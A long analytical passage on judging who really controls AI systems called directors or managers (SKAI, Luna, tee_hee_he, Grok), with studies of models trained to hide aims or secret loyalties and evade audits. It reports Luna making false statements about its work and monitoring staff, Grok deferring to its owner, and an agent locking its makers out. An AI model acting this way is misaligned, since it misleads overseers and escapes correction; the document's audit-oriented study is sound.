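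Article 54 also forbids directors to transfer their functions to other people. SKAI needs people to upload documents, configure the system and handle its votes, and Ospanov thinks this could sometimes count as delegation. The difficulty is greatest when the board votes without meeting, because each member then returns a signed ballot and somebody would have to sign SKAI's.

That has probably happened already. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report, the board held 21 meetings in 2025, five in person and 16 by absentee vote. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings after its election, so at least one of those six must have been an absentee vote. The report lists SKAI's attendance but not who submitted its ballot or how it voted.

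### What SKAI's vote is worth

The board decides by simple majority. For most of autumn 2025 it had six human members and SKAI, so SKAI's vote could change the result only if the humans split three to three. If they split that way on whether to issue bonds and SKAI voted in favour, the resolution would pass by four votes to three. If a court then held that SKAI was not a director, the vote would be tied and the resolution would fail, unless the chairman had a casting vote.

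Few people could bring such a case. Under the company law, a director who voted against a decision or did not take part in it can challenge it if it breached the required procedure. A shareholder can challenge an unlawful decision that harms its own interests or the company's, but the fund's only shareholder is the government, which elected SKAI. Ospanov still advises investors who do business with the fund to get a written promise of compensation in case a court invalidates a decision because SKAI took part.

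Legally, SKAI most likely gives advice and the human directors make the decisions, though no court seems to have ruled on the point. Parts of the fund's own reporting are consistent with this view. The stock exchange (KASE) received notice that SKAI was an independent director, yet Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* counts four independent directors on a board of eight, and all four are human. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes SKAI as a platform used in the board's work, and the digitalisation appendix of its *Annual Report 2025* calls SKAI both a digital board member and a new tool. However, KASE's notice of a later change, *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), refers to a board of "eight people", a total that includes SKAI.

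SKAI's vote has no legal force, but it could still influence the other members. If SKAI recommends a bond issue after analysing 17 years of board decisions, a director who disagrees may feel obliged to explain why. Whoever writes SKAI's instructions could then influence the board without attending its meetings. When SKAI joined, the media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told the news agency Fergana that people would set its prompts and that outsiders would never learn how they had worded them. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov, who chairs the board, has little need to influence it this way, since he heads the government that elects its members. It would be more useful to a manager who wanted the board to approve a project but had no vote.

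### Andon Market and its AI "owner"

Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI systems behave when they run real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Market sells books, candles, games and art prints. An AI agent called Luna manages it, using models from Anthropic and Google. The shop's website also calls it "AI-owned" and carries a message signed "Luna, Owner".

Luna cannot own a shop, because it is not a legal person. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and then let Luna "do whatever it wanted" with the premises, in the words of a company blog post quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*. If the shop closed after six months, the landlord would seek the other 30 months' rent from Andon Labs. The company also gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

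Within those limits, Luna seems to have made many decisions. It designed the shop, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found that it also handled stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greeted customers and filled the shelves. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the company's businesses as having no human "decision-makers".

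Petersson's claim is plausible for day-to-day decisions, but Andon Labs made several important ones itself, choosing the location, budget, goal and models. It is also the legal employer of the two full-time workers Luna hired, and guarantees their pay. This is a sensible protection, but it means Luna could not withhold their wages to meet its profit goal.

Luna's early results were mixed. It made mistakes with the staff rota and placed large orders the shop didn't need. It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Luna made false statements about what it had done, monitored employees and, because of a system error, tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan. An AI wrote the entry's summary from other material, so it is weaker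 evidence than a first-hand account.

The mistakes are some evidence that nobody was quietly correcting Luna's decisions, since a human manager would probably have cancelled an absurd order. This isn't proof, because a company running an experiment might let some errors through and stop others. Luna also made false statements, so an investigator could not rely on its account of who made a decision.

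Andon Labs has little reason to hide a human manager, because secret intervention would spoil its own experiment. But the shop's autonomy also makes it interesting to the press. Outsiders can visit the shop, talk to its staff and check who signed the lease, but to check who makes the decisions, they would need a complete record of the messages Andon Labs sent to Luna and the changes it made to Luna's instructions.

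### Skyfall's three companies

Skyfall similarly claims that an AI called Steve runs three companies that Skyfall acquired. But its own announcement says that a human owner sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions. This account is more believable than the headline, because Skyfall had an interest in making Steve sound as independent as possible and still mentioned the owner's role.

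The division may be workable, since many owners leave daily business to a manager and keep the largest decisions for themselves. But who controls the firm depends largely on who decides what counts as business-critical. If Steve decides, it could approve a ruinous contract without consulting anyone. If the owner can decide after seeing what Steve proposes, the owner can take over any decision.

Counting decisions would give a misleading picture of who controls such a company. Suppose Harrow's AI made 195 of the 200 large decisions (97.5%) by itself, and a human owner made the other five. If those five were to borrow £2 million, close two depots, drop the largest customer and sell the firm, the owner would have determined what happened to Harrow. An outsider would need to see a list of the decisions reserved for the owner and examples of proposals the owner changed or refused.

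Skyfall also has control because it bought the companies, so it can presumably replace their boards, whatever those boards have delegated to software. An ownership register should show this without any investigation of how Steve makes decisions.

### Nate, where people did the AI's work

Nate, an American startup, offered a shopping app that was supposed to complete a purchase on any retailer's website with one tap. The company's founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that the app used AI and needed people only in unusual cases, according to an indictment that federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced in April 2025. They charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, and alleged that he had raised more than $40 million through false claims about the technology.

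Prosecutors alleged that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. They also alleged that Nate had bought some AI technology and hired data scientists, but that its automation rate was effectively zero. The company ran out of money and sold its assets in January 2023, leaving investors with almost total losses. The indictment does not establish that the prosecutors' allegations are true.

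The technology news site The Information had reported in 2022 that people handled between 60% and 100% of Nate's transactions during 2021. That would put the automation rate between zero and 40%, with the prosecutors' figure at the bottom of the range. Part of the gap could come from different periods or different definitions. Suppose an app processes 1,000 purchases. Software fills in the address for 800 of them before a person checks the order and pays, and people handle the other 200 entirely by hand. The automation rate is 80% if any help from software counts, but zero if only purchases completed without a person count.

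The alleged fraud at Nate concerned who did the work, not who controlled the company. Customers chose what to buy and contractors typed in the orders, but neither group ran Nate. At Harrow, the automation rate might be close to 100% and Ms Rao could still determine the results, so an investor who checked only whether the AI was real would find nothing wrong.

### Which evidence showed who decided

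Legal documents did more than any other source to correct the public claims about the AI systems. The Albanian decree made Rama responsible for Diella, Kazakhstan's company law cast doubt on SKAI's vote, and the lease and employment arrangements at Andon Market were traced to Andon Labs. These documents are fairly easy to obtain, and other people rely on them, so those who draft them have some reason to be accurate. However, they identify who is responsible for a system, and someone else may be controlling it. Article 2 would read the same even if an engineer at AKSHI rewrote Diella's instructions every morning.

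Internal figures are useful only if they measure how much the AI contributed. If the prosecutors are right, Nate's automation rate showed that its AI was not doing the work. SKAI's attendance at six of seven meetings is almost no evidence of its influence, because a director can attend every meeting and never change a vote. A better figure would be the number of resolutions on which the human directors changed their position after reading SKAI's analysis.

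Employees can explain what a company's figures leave out. A business that pretends to use AI needs many workers, any of whom may talk to a journalist or an investigator, whereas a hidden controller who uses a real AI system may need none. Andon Market's attendants could describe what Luna tells them to do, but they would not necessarily know if somebody at Andon Labs had told Luna to say it.

Complete logs would be the most direct evidence, but outsiders do not seem to have them for Diella, SKAI, Luna or Steve. In each case, the organisation that says its AI makes decisions, or a body it controls, probably also holds the records that could disprove that claim. An independent copy of the records would help. Some developers have also tried to prove by technical means that nobody can intervene.

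## Who holds the keys: the Ooki DAO case and the tee_hee_he agent

It is easier to check whether software really runs itself when changing it requires a secret that a person either has or lacks. Cryptocurrency systems work this way. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept on many computers. To make a transaction, a person signs it with a private key, a long secret number, and anyone can check the signature without learning the key. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically, and their creators often keep keys that let them change or stop the programs. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that governs such programs by voting, and members with more digital tokens usually have more votes.

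### How Ooki's founders gave away the keys

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX, an American company that ran a set of smart contracts from 2019 for betting on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. A customer could, for example, make a bet worth five times the rise in one currency against another. The company had collected about $550,000 in fees by August 2021. It never registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading in the United States.

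bZeroX also kept administrator keys. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022), these keys let the company rewrite the smart contracts, suspend trading or withdrawals, and direct the funds inside. The company used them in February 2020, after anonymous traders had allegedly manipulated the outside price feeds that the software relied on. Those traders had no keys. They influenced the software by changing the prices it received, much as someone could influence Harrow's AI by leaving out the cheapest haulier's quote.

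On 23 August 2021 bZeroX transferred the keys to a DAO, which later took the name Ooki. A bZeroX founder had told users that the transfer would make the business "future-proof". The founder said that when regulators demanded compliance, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

The business continued much as before, with the same kinds of bets and fees. The day after the transfer, the founders proposed a budget for marketing, development and legal costs, which the token holders approved in September. In November a thief tricked one of the DAO's developers with a fraudulent message and allegedly stole assets through that developer. If so, a single developer still had access to money that the community supposedly controlled.

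### The case against the founders and the voters

On 22 September 2022, the CFTC settled with bZeroX and its founders, Bean and Kistner, for $250,000 and sued the DAO. The CFTC (2022) held the founders liable for the company's violations because they had controlled it, and for the DAO's violations because they were active members. It defined the DAO's members as the token holders who had voted.

One of the regulator's commissioners objected to that definition. Mersinger (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, imagined two token holders, only one of whom votes on a question unrelated to the violations. The voter becomes a member and may be personally liable, while the other holder does not become a member and is not liable. She warned that this would discourage people from voting, even for a proposal to obey the law.

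Mersinger accepted that the founders were liable for what bZeroX did while they controlled it. For the DAO's violations, she would have relied on aiding and abetting, which requires knowing about the wrongdoing and intentionally assisting it. The founders had set up the DAO to run the same business and had continued to promote it. Her approach seems fairer, because one vote among thousands may change nothing. But a regulator would have to prove what each person knew and did, which is difficult when most are anonymous.

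Nobody came to court to defend the DAO. One likely reason, according to Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, is that anyone who appeared might have shown that they were a member and therefore personally liable. On 8 June 2023 Judge William Orrick ruled for the CFTC by default. He held that the DAO was an association and therefore a "person" to whom the law applies. He imposed a penalty of $214,514 for each of three violations, $643,542 in total.

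The *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) also required the DAO's website to close. Judge Orrick thought this might be the only way to give the ban on further violations any effect. The *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (2023) noted that the order extended to companies that hosted the site or registered its domain name. These companies could cut customers off from the smart contracts without holding any keys.

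The judgment is a weak precedent, because Orrick assumed that the CFTC's factual claims were true and made no findings of his own. But when industry groups argued that the token holders' voting rights did not amount to operating a trading platform, he replied that the token holders controlled the keys, and that the keys governed the software. Another California court had gone further in an earlier private lawsuit, described in Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*. It ruled at a preliminary stage that anyone holding a DAO's tokens at the relevant time could be liable for the harm it did, whether or not they had voted.

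### Control or sufficient influence

FATF, which also sets the international standard on company ownership, had already published a test for who must register and check customers for money laundering in services like Ooki's. Under FATF's *Updated Guidance* (2021), the software itself has no such duties, but they may fall on its creators, owners, operators or anyone else who keeps "control or sufficient influence" over the service, even if much of it is automated.

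Governments can look at who can change the software's settings, who profits, and who has a continuing business relationship with the users, and they should ignore what the service calls itself. A token holder without control or sufficient influence has no duties under this test, so the person who voted once in Mersinger's example would have none.

FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance* (2026) defines control as the ability to take key decisions and lists practical signs of it. They include:

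- holding keys that can change, pause or shut down the service, especially if nobody has disclosed them;
- being able to set fees or risk limits alone;
- choosing the price feeds that the software relies on;
- receiving the fees;
- running the website through which customers reach the service;
- employing the main developers.

FATF also warns that a transfer to a DAO may be only nominal. The founders may keep special voting rights, make most of the proposals or receive most of the profit. If turnout is low, they may also control votes with few tokens. For example, if they hold 60,000 of a million tokens, or 6%, and holders vote only 100,000 tokens, including those 60,000, the founders cast 60% of the votes. FATF cites Ooki as an example of founders who kept control through their tokens, although Orrick made no finding about how many they held.

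The test covers most ways of disguising control, but governments have rarely applied it. According to FATF, only two of 142 jurisdictions have licensed or registered a service of this kind. Sometimes a regulator can tell that somebody controls a service but not who, because the blockchain shows account numbers rather than names. FATF's standards still apply, but the regulator has to fall back on the measures for services that nobody controls, such as warning banks about the risks.

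The US Congress has been working on a more formal test. The House of Representatives passed the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act in 2025. The bill would create a process for certifying a "mature blockchain system", according to the legislative tracker Amendment's summary, *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025* (2025). Certification would move responsibility for the system's assets from the securities regulator to the CFTC. The bill would also exempt some decentralised services from certain rules. By mid-September 2026, the Senate had voted to advance a bill on the structure of cryptocurrency markets, according to The News International's *US Senate advances landmark crypto bill to set new digital asset boundaries* (2026).

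A certificate would give businesses more certainty than FATF's list of signs. It would also give them a fixed test to design around, as the 3% rule did for Enron. If the test counted only tokens, founders could sell most of theirs and qualify while still writing every software update.

### An AI agent that locked its makers out

Ooki's founders wanted to persuade regulators that they no longer had control. In October 2024, members of Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, which develops technology for the Ethereum blockchain, tried to prove to the public that they did not control tee_hee_he, an AI agent they had built. The agent had its own X (formerly Twitter) account and cryptocurrency wallet.

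*Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes the problem Nous Research wanted to solve, which was that followers of earlier AI accounts could not tell whether a human had written a post. The people behind those accounts copied out the AI's posts by hand or at least had the passwords. Promising not to interfere did not settle the question, because nobody can prove they have forgotten a password.

The makers' solution was a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer's processor. A program inside it runs in isolation, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read its secrets or alter it. The program took over the accounts in three steps:

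1. The makers gave it the address and password of an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options, generated a new password inside the protected hardware, and replaced the old one.
2. It opened a web browser, logged in to the X account and changed that password too. It then linked the account to the email address it had just taken over, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions through which the makers might have got back in.
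3. It obtained permission to read and write posts directly through X's software interface, without the browser. After that it posted every 30 minutes.

The wallet was simpler. The program generated the private key inside the protected hardware and never sent it out.

Outsiders could check this through remote attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographic record of the program it is running. The record contained a hash, a short code calculated from the program and everything installed with it, so changing even one character of the program would change the hash. The chip signed the record with a key that outsiders could trace to Intel, the chip's manufacturer.

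The statement also named the X account. Because the program produced the statement immediately after changing the password, the statement linked the program to that account. A sceptic could read the published source code to make sure it never revealed the password early, calculate the hash and compare it with the one Intel's chip had signed. If the two matched, the code the sceptic had read was the code that was running. Few followers could do all this, and the announcement had "TODO" in several places where it should have told readers where to find the files.

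The protected hardware has known weaknesses, so the statement also reports whether the machine's basic software has been updated to a version known to be secure.

Seven days after launch, the program was due to print the passwords in a log so that the makers could recover the account or give it to another AI. The attestation was therefore no evidence of who controlled the account after the first week. The makers could also switch off the machine at any time.

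### What happened after the launch

Phala, whose software framework the agent ran on, reports in *truth of AI Agent* that the agent started at 3:16 pm Pacific time on 29 October. The agent's first post gave its wallet address. By 4:45 pm, somebody unconnected with the makers had created a cryptocurrency called $TEE. ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* describes a surge in the coin's value within six hours. The makers said the experiment was not connected with any coin. Whoever created $TEE had none of the agent's passwords, but could still use its fame to attract buyers.

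A later project on the Flashbots forum, *TEE.CEO*, gave an AI in protected hardware the title of chief executive, but its public work was modest. It scored projects that people posted to it on X and distributed tokens for use on a test network. It replied only to projects that scored more than 30 points. The hardware can show that the scores weren't altered, but someone still had to choose the 30-point threshold.

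### Influence without keys

Nous Research calls an AI without this kind of attestation "a very sophisticated puppet". But an AI with it can still do exactly what its makers want, because they wrote its program before locking themselves out. Attestation proves that nobody has changed the program since then.

The language model that wrote tee_hee_he's posts ran outside the protected hardware. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to AI models, and the makers acknowledged that they were trusting it to do so faithfully. Someone at OpenRouter or at the company running the model could in principle have replaced every reply without knowing a password. Whoever trained the model had also shaped what it was likely to write.

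People who supply an agent with information can influence it too. If an agent reads replies to its posts, anyone on X can try to persuade it of something, just as the traders in 2020 gave bZeroX's software false prices. The attestation would remain valid because the program would be working as written.

Of the seven ways to steer an AI manager, a system like tee_hee_he's can block live messages from its makers and later changes to the standing instructions. It does much less to stop people steering the AI through the choice of model or the information it sees. The makers could still replace the agent by switching off the machine and starting another.

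### Ms Rao's password

Ms Rao's password resembles bZeroX's administrator keys because it lets her change how the software behaves without anyone's agreement. Unlike the keys, it does not let her move money directly, and the bank's £20,000 limit would still apply if she told Harrow's AI to spend more.

Ms Rao closely fits FATF's description of a controller, although its rules on these services do not cover freight companies. She alone can change the settings, Harrow has not disclosed her access, and her consultancy receives 60% of the profit. The developer fits part of the description too, since it can alter the model and could presumably reset her password. An investigator looking only for whoever has the keys would find two possible controllers, and would have to look at how each had used their access at Harrow.

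The question is still a good place to start, because the developer's access list should answer it without anyone having to count her messages.

Ms Rao might respond as Ooki's founders did, by handing control to a group. Suppose she gives a committee of five control of the standing instructions. Any change needs three votes, and three of the members work for her consultancy. She no longer has the password, but her employees have enough votes to make any change she wants. If she proposes every change and the committee has never refused one, the transfer is nominal in FATF's sense.

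Giving the password to Mr Cole would not be enough either, because she would still know it. He would have to choose a new one, then remove her recovery address, phone number, connected apps and open sessions, as tee_hee_he's program did. An investigator told that somebody has given up control can check the same items and ask the developer whether it could let that person back in.

The hardest case would be if she gave up her access completely. Suppose she instructs the AI to buy fuel only from three suppliers, all of which she secretly owns. She then locks the instructions inside protected hardware and keeps no way to change them. An attestation would correctly show that nobody, including her, could change the instructions. But the AI would still buy all fuel from her companies, and Mr Cole could stop using the AI but could not remove that instruction.

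Ms Rao would have no keys for an investigator to find, so a case under FATF's test would have to rest largely on the money she made from the fuel. Under Mersinger's approach, an investigator would consider what she knew and did at the start, but she could be liable for aiding and abetting only if Harrow broke a law, and buying overpriced fuel may not be illegal. An investigator would do better to read the locked instructions and find out who owns the three suppliers. That would work only because she had written the preference down rather than having it trained into the model.

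## Examining the model: Grok's instructions and a planted hidden aim

Whether a preference was written into an AI's instructions or trained into the model makes a large difference to anyone looking for it. In 2025, people found both kinds in Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on its own website and on the social network X.

### The change in May and the published instructions

In May 2025 Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* that this person had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI investigated but did not disclose who it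 was.

It was the second such incident that year. In February a change to the instructions had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, and xAI blamed an employee, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. After the May incident, xAI promised stricter checks on changes and began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

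When users complained in July that Grok's answers had moved to the right, an expert could point to new lines in its published instructions telling it to assume that some media information was biased, Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper's reporters then put 41 political questions to Grok under the published instructions from different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose without neutral statistics under the May instructions. It named the left under the 6 July instructions, which told it to give "politically incorrect" answers.

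By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half the questions and left on about a third, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers. Asking the same questions under different instructions gives much better evidence of their effect than comparing old posts, which were replies to different people about different events.

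The instructions did not show who had wanted the changes, but Musk often said that he had. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates. Someone trying to hide their control of an AI would be less open about such changes.

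The published history also had gaps. In early July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". According to KEYT, xAI blamed a code update that had been active for 16 hours and quoted the instructions responsible, including one not to be afraid to offend politically correct people. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text was missing from the history xAI had published, which the company was updating by hand. An investigator should therefore ask for the text that the software actually sent to the model, since a published copy may omit the version in use during an incident.

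The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight companies and found that only xAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed standing instructions for their leading systems. Anthropic's disclosures covered its website and mobile apps but not its service for businesses that build their own products on Claude. Harrow's AI manager would be such a product, with instructions that Ms Rao wrote, so even a very open developer would probably not publish them.

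### Deference without an order

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July 2025. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking which side it supported and requesting a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict, displayed a line of reasoning about his influence, and answered "Israel".

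The instructions didn't mention Musk and told Grok to search for sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that the model knew xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked for his position when a user asked for its own. On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation, saying the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions and had then searched for xAI's or Musk's statements so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that Grok's responses must come from independent analysis. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that xAI had already said it was working on a fix to the underlying model, which suggests the company thought the habit came at least partly from training.

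The behaviour was also inconsistent. In another user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran broader searches and produced a table of arguments for both sides. Someone who asked only once, using "one", would have missed the pattern.

Grok 4 searched for its owner's views, although no direction from Musk seems to have prompted the searches. The rule on shadow directors fits this behaviour poorly, because it requires a board "accustomed to act" on someone's directions or instructions. Suppose Harrow's AI read in the company's files that Ms Rao's consultancy receives 60% of the profit, and began checking her old emails before each large decision. She could get her way without sending the AI a message, perhaps without knowing it. An investigator who looked for such messages would find none, but could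 find the email checks in a log of the AI's searches.

### A hidden aim and four teams of auditors

Grok displayed its searches, but a trained preference can affect decisions without leaving such an obvious trace. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an experiment Anthropic published in March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a secret aim and asked four auditing teams to discover it.

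The researchers trained their model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score an AI's answers during training, whenever it could. One such flaw might be giving extra marks for an irrelevant detail. As a result of this training, the model picked up habits such as recommending bottled water too often. Researchers later built an open copy of the model, using a method that *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises. The copy learned from invented documents, then from examples of the behaviour, and finally from training that discouraged it from disclosing its aim.

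Three of the four teams found the aim. They had access to the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The fourth team, which failed, could only send the model messages and read its replies. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing answers, and examining the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into features that people can label.

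One team's failure is weak evidence that access matters, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. But a follow-up with AI auditors also suggests that access matters. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single AI auditor solved the same puzzle 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many auditors run in parallel raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success.

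### What auditors found in 2026

The advantage of looking inside a model became less clear when more models were tested. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and extra training not to confess it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator limited to ordinary chat identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text rather than as a conversation between a user and an assistant.

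The scoring behind these figures was generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right. A liquidator with ten theories about who controlled Harrow would still have to find out which of them, if any, was correct.

Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. Tools that read a model's internals helped with some of the easier models but on average made the investigator slightly worse on those with the stronger training. An outside auditor would not know in advance which kind of model Harrow had rented.

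*How to train your model organism* (2026) found similarly uneven results with medical models that had planted biases. All three methods of looking inside the model helped an AI auditor detect racial bias, but one made the auditor worse at detecting age bias. Ordinary questioning worked best on the models that tended to mention the bias in their own words.

Shenoy and colleagues tried to make models describe their own habits. They trained an add-on using hundreds of models with known behaviours, then attached it to models that were not used in the training. On AuditBench, an investigator with this tool succeeded 59% of the time. When questioned with the add-on attached, the open copy of Anthropic's model revealed 16 of its 52 planted habits, compared with two without it. But the model never stated the aim behind those habits.

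At Harrow, that would be like learning that the AI favours two hauliers, a particular bank and long leases, without learning that Ms Rao has an interest in all of them. The auditor could still find the connection in ownership records.

Human judgment still helps. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditor correctly classified five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The automated auditor alone would have caught only one. Those three models did not try to hide, so the result gives little reassurance about a model that tries to.

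### Models secretly loyal to one person

The planted aim closest to Ms Rao's situation is a secret loyalty, in which a model covertly advances one person's interests and otherwise behaves normally. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish it from a simpler backdoor, in which a particular phrase triggers the unwanted behaviour. They warn that more capable models could pursue a secret loyalty across many situations without any trigger.

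In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained an open model, in three sizes, to have a limited hidden aim of favouring one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. It did so in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger this behaviour, and in at most 1% of those where a different politician stood to benefit.

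They then questioned the models with five fixed sets of prompts. None detected the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and the best result then was only 17%. Knowing what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty did not help without the name. This is partly because the loyalty was narrow. Even when an automated auditor knew both the name and the trigger, the loyalty appeared in only 40% to 50% of its conversations.

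Searching without a suspect takes many conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible combination of person and trigger, and as an example say each might need 20 conversations. With 50 possible people and 40 possible triggers, that makes 40,000 conversations.

Company investigators have an advantage here because they can trace who profits. Ms Rao receives 60% of the profit, so hers is an obvious name to test. An auditor could show Harrow's AI 50 proposals from her consultancy, then the same 50 under the name of an unconnected firm. If the AI accepted 45 of hers and 20 of the other firm's, the difference would be strong evidence that her name mattered. The auditor would first have to remove any instructions or records that gave the AI an ordinary reason to prefer her, such as a note that her consultancy had always delivered on time.

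Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had another AI rate samples of the data for signs of trouble. When one example in eight was planted, five of the seven worst-rated samples were planted. When about one in 32 was planted, one of the three worst-rated samples was, which would still be enough to start an investigation. However, training data can pass such screening and still change a model's aims.

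### What access an outside auditor would need

An auditor who can only chat with Harrow's AI could swap names on proposals and look for suspicious patterns, but could not reliably rule out a hidden preference. On top of the instruction history and message log that a financial auditor should request, a thorough examination would require:

- the exact version of the model that made the decisions, with its settings;
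- complete logs of the documents, search results and tool replies that the model received, and of what it produced;
- permission to rerun decisions with parts of the model's input changed or removed;
- the ability to search the training data and records of where it came from;
- access to the weights, or to staff who can run tests on them.

Harrow could supply some of the logs. The developer would have to supply most of the rest, and its rental contract with Harrow may not require it to. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep tamper-proof logs and auditable records of their training data, so the evidence would at least exist. The Future of Life Institute notes that the EU's code of practice for AI developers also commits signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. That presumably means the developer's own instructions, not text that a customer's consultant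 adds later.

A developer has good reasons not to hand over a model's weights, which are valuable and easy to copy. It could instead let an auditor run tests on its premises, with remote attestation to show that the tested model is the one Harrow used. Harrow's financial auditor would probably need a specialist for this.

Some of these items are more urgent than others. Ms Rao works through messages and standing instructions, so the logs, the model version and permission to rerun decisions would help the auditor a great deal. The auditor would need the weights and training data mainly to investigate the developer, or anyone else who could have influenced the training.

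### Replaying Harrow's 200 decisions

Suppose an auditor has the instruction history, the complete logs, the exact model and permission to rerun decisions. The auditor can then give the model everything it received before each of Harrow's 200 large decisions and compare the new decisions with the originals. All the figures here are invented.

The auditor first reruns the decisions with nothing changed, and 12 come out differently. Those 12 differ only because the model's replies vary, as Grok's did on Israel and Palestine. The auditor then removes Ms Rao's standing instructions, leaves everything else in place, and reruns the decisions. This time 90 differ from the originals.

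90 − 12 = 78 decisions, or 39% of 200.

Without the unchanged rerun, the auditor might attribute all 90 changes to the instructions, although about 12 would probably have happened anyway. The difference, 78, is an estimate of how many decisions depended on the instructions, but it may be too low because random variation can also hide some of their effect. If every decision were a simple yes or no with the same chance of varying, the true number would be nearer 89, because a few answers that should have changed would have switched back at random.

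Repeated runs would show which decisions the instructions changed. The auditor could run the Leeds lease decision ten times with the instructions and ten times without them. If the AI signs every time with them and never without them, the instructions almost certainly decided the outcome. If it signs seven times with them and five times without, the evidence is weak. A court ruling on one disputed contract would care more about the results for that contract than about the total number of decisions changed.

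The auditor also has to choose what to compare the instructions with. Deleting them leaves an AI that may not know it is supposed to run a freight company cautiously, or at all. Some of the 90 changes might come from the lack of any guidance and have little to do with Ms Rao's particular wishes. A fairer comparison might replace her text with a plain one, such as "run Harrow profitably, pay its debts on time and obey the law". The results might then look like this:

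| Rerun | Decisions that changed | Excess over the unchanged rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 12 | – |
| Ms Rao's instructions replaced with the plain text | 52 | 40 (20 percentage points) |
| Ms Rao's instructions removed | 90 | 78 (39 percentage points) |

Ms Rao's lawyers would prefer the 40 and the liquidator the 78. Both figures are correct, but 40 is the better estimate of how far her policies moved Harrow from what bland instructions would have produced. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a similar problem with tests that look for a developer's influence by comparing its model with other companies' models, because the result may depend on which models are chosen. An auditor should therefore choose the bland instructions before seeing the results, and preferably get both sides to agree to them.

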